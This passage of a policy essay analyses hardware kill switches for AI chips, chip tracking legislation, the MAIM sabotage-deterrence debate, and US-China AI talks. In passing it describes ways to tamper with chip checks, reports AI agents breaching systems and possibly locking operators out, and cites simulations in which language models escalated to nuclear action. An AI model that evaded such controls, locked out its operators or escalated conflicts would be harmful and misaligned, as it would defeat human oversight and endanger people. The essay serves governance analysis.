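*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that shutting down or slowing chips remotely should require the agreement of several countries. It also cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who shares Castro's worry that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Requiring joint agreement might reassure those buyers, but only if their governments could outvote Washington.

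### Chips already sold and chips made at home

An off-switch in new chips does not affect chips already sold. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If that growth continued, and every new chip had a switch from a certain date, the older chips would hold half the total computing power after ten months and about 6% after 40 months.

The older chips would still work, though. They would become poorly suited to training the largest models, but running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a state could use them for hacking for years. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to find existing stockpiles before they become too scattered to track. It also suggests steering small buyers towards rented computing, so that chips stay in a few large data centres.

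A state that makes its own advanced chips can leave out the switch. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could gradually withdraw this way from any agreement based on flexHEG, but they think it might stay in anyway. In their simple model, an agreement can hold if other members would detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75%. The members would also have to believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

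A simplified calculation shows why these figures are near the boundary. Give staying in the agreement a value of 1, winning a value of 1.5, and losing or catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost the same as staying in. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% would get about 1.10 and have a reason to leave. The agreement therefore depends heavily on rivals sharing a fear of AI, which no chip can provide.

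Domestic production is hard to start. In 2023, three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated advanced chip manufacturing. Ansari thinks this concentration makes hardware controls possible, but he warns that it may weaken before the controls are ready.

American export policy also limits what an off-switch could do, because the United States refuses to sell China its best AI chips. A switch could still stop chips that are smuggled into China or that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China also has a reason to avoid American chips with hidden controls, and in 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected hidden controls in the company's chips.

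Licences for data-centre chips would also not cover most robots, including the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which carried only a small, cheap computer. Petrie and colleagues speculate about fitting flexHEG devices to military drones, but say it would be very difficult to stop anyone from swapping the device out during a conflict.

### Tampering and stolen keys

Owners have the chip in their own laboratories and can take as long as they like to attack it. They can disturb its voltage or hit it with a laser at the moment it checks a licence, to try to make it skip the check. They can also rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks would make both methods impractical on a large scale, and that the circuits on advanced chips are too fine for most ion-beam machines.

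Petrie's main scenario is a secret private project with a budget of $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He considers a government that openly attacks chips in its possession a harder test. Such a government may have its own chip designers and code-breakers, or agents in the factory who can add a hidden way around the switch. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. An off-switch meant to control a rival state would have to pass the harder test, and none has yet been tested that way.

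Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, a protected area on Intel's processors. He concludes that perfect protection is unrealistic and that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This standard suits an inspection agreement better than a kill switch. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows that the owner has cheated, but by then the switch may no longer work.

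An attacker who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences without tampering with the chip. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Rules that protect against one of these dangers tend to increase the other. If all three key holders must sign, a thief needs all three keys, but the permanent loss of any one key stops every chip. If one signature is enough, the chips can keep working after two keys are lost, but a thief needs only one key.

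Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, each with its own keys, stealing one batch's keys would free only a tenth of the chips. Using separate keys helps only if they are also stored apart.

### Where American law stands

The main American proposal, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), is about finding AI chips rather than disabling them. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 to help stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version required neither location tracking nor a remote off-switch.

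In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a fuller version to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported AI chips carry, or come with, some means of detecting illegal diversion. Acceptable means would include on-site audits, location checks by signal, and statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips.

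A location check of this kind measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

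If a chip had to confirm its location before it would work, whoever ran the servers that checked it could switch it off by not replying. The June text does not direct the department to require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and it does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not ban kill switches either, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact. The rules would not cover chips inside the United States or chips that aren't meant for AI data centres, and the department could waive them if they harmed American competitiveness.

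In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

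Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reports that the company decided to require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips. Chips must be found before they can be stopped, and tracking makes that easier, but it doesn't let anyone switch them off.

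Political pressure grew in November, partly because of allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act to the final defence bill. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

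Even if the measure becomes law, it will take effect slowly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the March text extended the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler who knew the date could bring the missing chips back in time to be counted.

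## Threatening sabotage instead of agreeing on a switch

An off-switch in a chip works against a rival only if the rival buys the chip or accepts the switch. A state that can't count on either could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats could stop any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt's company makes the Bumblebee drone, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

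"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) might build weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every state expects this, none has much reason to begin.

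### The ladder

The attacks escalate from the least provocative to the most. A state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model, and then to open cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres are the last resort among attacks on AI itself. Beyond those, the state threatens things unrelated to AI, which could mean a general war. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival a chance to back down.

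Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default and claim that it already describes relations between AI powers, but elsewhere in the paper they write only that it "may soon exist between major powers". They deny advocating attacks, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But they recommend ways to keep the threat effective, such as placing data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer civilians.

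There is little public evidence that the great powers already behave this way. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from an American AI safety institute, asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage against AI development, apart from export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that American officials assume they are ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and see no decisive defeat approaching. Successful covert sabotage would stay hidden, so its absence from the news proves little, but a threat can't deter anyone until someone makes it.

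### Seeing a project in time

A state has to recognise a dangerous project before it is finished. Large data centres are easy to find. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). It is much harder to find out what the computers inside are doing.

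In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres could mislead in both directions. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real bid that relied on better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

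Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could also hide its computers by putting them underground or spreading the work across many sites. A commenter on their essay defends MAIM by suggesting that states could agree to keep their computing centralised. That might work, but the simplest version of MAIM is supposed to do without such agreements.

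Spying may also be easier for one side. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, because American AI companies guard their secrets poorly and an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can learn something, though, from the models that Chinese companies publish.

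### Unclear red lines and fast progress

A red line is an act that a state has said it will answer with an attack. The main red line Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. They chose it because it is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming.

MIRI objects that a state could approach this line in steps too small to justify a war. Each new model might do slightly more of the AI research without appearing to cross the line. A model built for ordinary programming would also be better at AI research, and engineers can improve a finished model in ways its own developers didn't foresee. A foreign government would have to track these changes from abroad.

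Hendrycks and his co-authors propose threatening sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to observe, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both sides would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could move from heavily to fully automated research without outsiders noticing.

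Another dispute is about the pace of progress. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set an earlier threshold if necessary. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack.

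Abecassis and Mazarr make incompatible forecasts about the pace of AI progress, but either would undermine MAIM if correct. The threat works best if progress is fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but slow enough for its rivals to detect and interrupt that progress. Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast falls in that range, but a forecast is a weak basis for deciding to attack another nuclear power.

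### Doing enough damage

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to damage. Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Recent attacks support part of this argument. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reports that the attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre project in the Emirates but didn't strike it. The attacks are good evidence that cheap drones can disable expensive computing sites. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because the sites were commercial buildings in third countries and nobody was using them to try to build superintelligence.

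The main objection is that sabotage would delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance throughout its training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. The critique also describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither sabotage nor missile strikes stopped AI development in any of these games. The critique acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of a war game depend on what its designers assume.

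Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He is right if the aim is to cripple a rival's whole AI industry. But an attacker that wanted to interrupt one very large training run might need to damage only a few buildings, though the owner could then move the work elsewhere.

Attacking the electricity supply may not be enough either. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note that backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper is about what American authorities could do at home, but a foreign attacker would face the same generators and batteries.

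Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, because a state that protects its project has less money and time for research, and its rivals gain time to negotiate. This is reasonable if the attacker has a plan for the extra months. An attacker without a plan will face the same choice again when the project recovers, against a better-prepared opponent.

### Making the threat credible

Governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think these attitudes would have to change before rivals took a threat of sabotage seriously. They also argue that a rival could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

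Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. This is a better answer to doubts that states would prepare attacks than to doubts that they would carry them out.

American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what Washington should do if China is about to develop AI that matches human intelligence. In the passages quoted, Stokes ranks bombing last and calls it the most dangerous option, although the headline suggests he favours it. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". An adversary reading this would have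 some reason to take the threat of a cyberattack seriously, but less reason to expect bombing.

A rival may believe a threat of sabotage and still not be deterred. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr observed in an earlier RAND critique that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. If sabotage succeeds 60% of the time, a state that continues has a 40% chance of keeping its project and risks little beyond the money it spends. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which would put the threat at the top of the escalation ladder.

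Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue no matter what if it expected such a response. They think the threats would be useful even against a state that did continue, because they could steer it towards less dangerous methods.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state strikes before the danger arrives instead of retaliating after an attack.

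Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Each side could safely wait then because its weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to attack, since a rival with superintelligence could block it. In the earlier RAND critique, he and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how it might go wrong if a state fears that its rival believes the state is close to superintelligence and is about to attack it, so the state attacks first.

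Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, its origin is clear and the retaliation is almost certain to succeed. None of this is true of an AI project or of the sabotage meant to stop it. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to a situation described by the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can raise the risk of an accident.

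Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the sabotaged project fails regardless. They also say that most of the dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack one another even if nobody had invented the term.

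The last point is fair, but whether MAIM makes the race safer depends on what its recommendations add. More communication and agreed inspections would probably help. Publicly committing to sabotage might make the race more dangerous, because it would give each side a stronger reason to hide its work.

### What an attacker has to weigh

Sabotage pays only if the chance of success times the harm avoided exceeds the direct cost plus the expected cost of retaliation:

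p × H > C + q × R

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, H is the harm it would avoid, C is its direct cost, q is the chance of retaliation and R is the damage from retaliation. The attacker can't be sure that the project is a real bid for dominance, so H is the loss from such a bid multiplied by the chance that the project is one.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a successful bid would cost the attacker 200 units and that the attacker puts the chance of a real bid at 50%. H is then 100. A cyberattack has a 60% chance of success and costs 5. There is a 20% chance of retaliation, which would cost 200. The expected benefit is

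0.6 × 100 = 60,

and the expected cost is

5 + 0.2 × 200 = 45.

The attack yields a net gain of 15. The table changes these assumptions, so the missile strike carries a loss of 20 instead of 5 and a 70% chance of retaliation.

| Situation | Chance of success | Believed chance of a real bid | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, as above | 60% | 50% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
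| The owner hardens the data centre | 30% | 50% | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| The attacker takes the hardening as proof of a bid | 30% | 90% | 54 | 45 | +9 |
| The chance of retaliation is 50% | 60% | 50% | 60 | 105 | −45 |
| Missile strike on the hardened site | 90% | 50% | 90 | 160 | −70 |
| Missile strike by an attacker who is nearly certain | 90% | 90% | 162 | 160 | +2 |

Hardening, which means protecting a site against attack, makes the cyberattack a bad choice as long as the attacker's opinion of the project stays the same. If the attacker concludes that only a state with something to hide would build such defences, the attack becomes worthwhile again. An attacker who is nearly certain of this might even consider missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile strikes alone and would be dangerously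 unstable.

Defenders and critics of MAIM therefore give opposite advice about hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI systems so that no rival would expect an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

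In the illustration, hardening prevents the cyberattack unless the attacker puts the chance of a real bid above 75%. The defences alone probably shouldn't raise the estimate that far, because data centres also need ordinary protection against thieves, criminal hackers and, since March 2026, drones. Hardening is more alarming if it comes with unusual secrecy, or if the owner buries a site at great expense.

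An attacker can also misread a harmless project. In the first row of the table, it believes the chance of a real bid is 50%. If better intelligence would have put the chance at 10%, the expected benefit is only 12, and the attack leaves the attacker worse off by 33. It attacks anyway, because it has to act on what it believes. At the table's figures, the attacker will think the unhardened data centre is worth attacking if it puts the chance above 37.5%.

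The result is even more sensitive to the damage retaliation would do. If retaliation might be nuclear and would do damage of 2,000, a 10% chance of it is an expected loss of 200, which is as much as the attacker could lose to the rival's project. No attack would then leave the attacker better off, however likely it was to succeed. This supports Wildeford and Delaney's claim that a nuclear power could deter sabotage. But a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would put its loss from the project far above 200, and might accept the risk of retaliation.

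### How sabotage differs from a kill switch

The holder of a working kill switch can stop a particular system at a chosen moment, and the system's owner can restart it when the danger has passed. A saboteur may not even know whether the attack worked, because a slowdown in a training run could also come from an ordinary fault. The saboteur also has to rely on spies to learn whether the owner has recovered.

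The effect may also be temporary, so H in the inequality should include only the harm that the attack prevents. If the rival rebuilds and the delay prevents half the harm, the benefit of the original cyberattack falls from 60 to 30, which is no longer enough to justify it. Repeating the attack would probably be harder, as with Stuxnet.

The most serious difference from an agreed switch is that the victim may mistake sabotage for the start of a war. When a large data centre fails, the government can't immediately tell whether a rival wants to stop one training run or to disable the country's computers before an invasion. The confusion is worse if the armed forces use the same site. Building data centres in remote places would reduce civilian deaths but would not make the attacker's intentions clearer.

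Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early attacks could warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival realises that its project was sabotaged and understands why. Explaining the attack invites retaliation, but an attack kept secret may slow the project without warning the rival. With an agreed switch, both sides would know in advance what a shutdown meant.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard MAIM as a way to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists joint off-switches as a possible later step, and these would require each rival's consent.

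## Whether governments will accept a rival's control

An agreed switch would avoid most of the technical problems of sabotage, because the operator would install the receiver itself. But the operator would have to consent, and no government has publicly given a rival a working kill switch for its AI. The evidence therefore comes from arguments about what a government would gain or lose, and from how the United States and China have acted when they suspected hidden controls or discussed milder limits.

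### Four reasons to refuse

A government that receives such an offer can argue as follows:

1. The rival could use the switch in a crisis.
2. Nobody could enforce the rival's promise not to.
3. Somebody else could steal the mechanism.
4. Forces that depend on the switch would deter less, even if nobody ever used it.

If all four premises hold, the switch weakens the state in the situation its armed forces exist for. Anyone who favours accepting it must either undermine the premises or show that the state gets something more valuable in return.

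A state would be most tempted to use a switch against a rival when the two are close to war. If it could ground the rival's drones for a day, it might control the air for that day without firing a shot. One safeguard is to delay the switch's effect. A 72-hour delay would make the switch useless for a surprise attack, because the system's owner would have three days to disconnect the receiver, but the switch could still interrupt a training run that takes months. An owner acting in bad faith could also disconnect the receiver, but if the receiver reported regularly, the rival would at least learn that the owner had broken the agreement.

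States often keep agreements because breaking them would hurt their own interests, even though no court can make a great power keep its promise. If each state holds a switch over the other's AI, a state that misuses its switch can expect the other to retaliate in kind. This threat is a weaker deterrent if one side depends much more heavily on AI, because that side has more to lose from an exchange of shutdowns. It also fails if the first shutdown disables the systems the victim needs to retaliate. Each side would therefore need a way to send its stop order that the other couldn't switch off.

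A stolen code would work for a terrorist group or a third country as well as for the rival. The holder could make theft harder by changing the codes often and requiring several officials to approve their use. A state that keeps a kill switch for its own systems already runs some of this risk, so only the extra risk counts against an agreed switch. That could still be large, because the state can't supervise how the rival guards its copy.

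An armed force deters an attacker who expects the force to work. If the attacker thinks it can ground a drone fleet, the fleet deters less as soon as its owner installs the kill-switch receivers. The two governments could avoid this loss of deterrence by exempting the forces they rely on for it and applying the switch only to civilian data centres or experimental systems. But the agreement would then leave out the weapons each side most wants to be able to stop.

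### Fear of an accident

A government might accept these risks if it feared an accident that neither state could contain alone. An essay on the website of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI instability in one country can quickly spread across the world, whether it begins in cyber operations or in autonomous military systems. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shut down Chinese hospitals instead, the Chinese government might not have believed the shutdown was an accident.

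Some experiments also suggest that AI systems could worsen a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Another team got similar results with 12 newer models. The experiments were set in invented worlds, so they show that this failure is possible but not how likely it is in a real command centre.

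The danger of an accident doesn't by itself justify giving a rival a switch, though. The owner knows its system better and can usually reach it sooner. The rival's switch helps only if the owner can't act, perhaps because the system has locked its operators out, or won't act because officials refuse to believe that anything is wrong. In other accidents, the two states would get most of the benefit of such a switch by warning each other quickly and shutting down their own systems.

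### Weighing the offer

Suppose, as an illustration, that a state sees a 1% chance each year of an AI emergency that would cost it 100 units and that the rival's switch would prevent. The switch is then worth

0.01 × 100 = 1 unit a year.

The state also sees a 5% chance each year that the rival will use the switch wrongly, which would cost 40 units. The switch therefore costs it

0.05 × 40 = 2 units a year,

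and the state refuses. If reciprocity cuts the chance of wrongful use to 1%, the cost falls to 0.4 and the state accepts. The two sides balance at 2.5%. The next table shows how easily other changes reverse the decision.

| Assumptions | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of wrongful use | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| 1% chance of wrongful use | 1 | 0.4 | Accept |
| 1%, plus a 2% chance of theft that does the same damage | 1 | 1.2 | Refuse |
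| 1%, plus a loss of deterrence worth 0.7 a year | 1 | 1.1 | Refuse |
| 1%, but the owner could stop nine in ten of the emergencies itself | 0.1 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| 5%, but a 3% chance of an emergency | 3 | 2 | Accept |

Yearly averages also conceal the problem of a crisis. Suppose one year in ten brings a serious confrontation. The chance of wrongful use is 0.5% in a quiet year but 30% in a year of confrontation, when reciprocity no longer restrains the rival. The average is

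0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.45%,

which makes the switch cost about 1.4 units a year. The state refuses, even though the rival would behave very well in nine years out of ten.

In the table's last row, the state accepts even without reciprocity because it thinks an emergency is three times as likely. Two governments could agree about how the switch works and how far to trust each other, yet reach opposite decisions because one thinks an AI emergency is more likely.

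### China's suspicions about Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained location tracking or remote shutdown technology.

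Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden means of access. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. His argument is the theft premise, though Nvidia also had a commercial interest in protecting its sales.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there was still a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could then buy under licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi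 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These events fit the view that governments will refuse a rival's control, since the regulator acted on an unproven suspicion. But China also wants to develop its own chip industry, and it may have found the security concern useful in trade talks. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how much each motive mattered. The dispute was also about a hidden control that only the American side would hold. China would have had stronger reasons to consider a disclosed switch paired with an equal one over American chips, but nobody offered that.

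The American government is no more willing to accept foreign control of its own systems. A rival with a kill switch could disable AI that American national security agencies rely on, which the presidential memorandum of June 2026 was meant to prevent.

### From Geneva to an incident channel

The two governments have also negotiated about AI directly, and held their first formal talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated that dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated it more as a way to manage security risks.

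In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that China's official summary made the same point. The statement concerns how each state makes its own decisions. It does not give either state control over the other's nuclear forces or a way to check who is in charge of them.

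When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The visit also produced new boards for trade and investment, but a Council on Foreign Relations analysis suggests that the trade board left out the hardest subjects, including AI and military technology. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the AI talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. It is easier for the two governments to start with a shared concern about third parties than with controls on each other. Quartz reported in July that China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political.

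Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which nearly match. The White House used "Super Intelligence" where China used "AI", and promised the next exchange by November, while China put it in November. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

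The announcement left practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

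A channel of this kind could carry a request to stop an AI system, but the owner would decide whether to comply. It would be most useful in an accident, when the owner wants to help and doesn't yet know what its system is doing. If staff were always on duty, a warning wouldn't sit unread as OpenAI's did after the Medicare breach. The channel wouldn't help against a deliberate attack, and the attacker's government could use it to deny the attack.

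Bessent has said that later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

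### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to improve communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's statement, not an agreement between the two leaders, and its passage on AI doesn't mention armed forces. The accounts don't contradict each other, but the Chinese one doesn't confirm Bessent's claim.

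According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement issued after the talks included the military agreement. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen agreement would go much further if Bessent described it accurately, but the public has only his word and Trump's for what it contains. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but that the White House did not respond to a request for more details.

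Bessent's own words could also support very different rules. Requiring a human in "any military decisions" would seem to forbid a drone that picks its own target, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" might allow that drone, since one attack on a petrol station would probably not count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

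The leaders announced no inspections, no definition of human involvement, and no means for one state to stop the other's systems. Their governments also kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent saw no conflict between winning the AI race and keeping humans in charge of military operations. He may be right about a promise that each state carries out by itself, but a state determined to stay ahead would find it much harder to accept a switch that could remove its lead.

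### Three ways to arrange a stop

Two states that wanted an agreed way to stop dangerous AI could give each other a direct switch, hold a switch jointly, or each promise to stop its own systems and let the other check.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the system | What the owner risks | What the rival risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's direct switch | The rival alone | Wrongful use or theft | A disconnected receiver, or systems the owner has hidden |
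| Switch that needs both states | The two together | Little, because it can refuse | The owner's refusal |
| Verified self-shutdown | The owner | Inspectors learning its secrets | Delay, or hidden copies |

Of the three, only a direct switch could stop a system against its owner's wishes at the moment of use, which makes it the one a government is least likely to accept.

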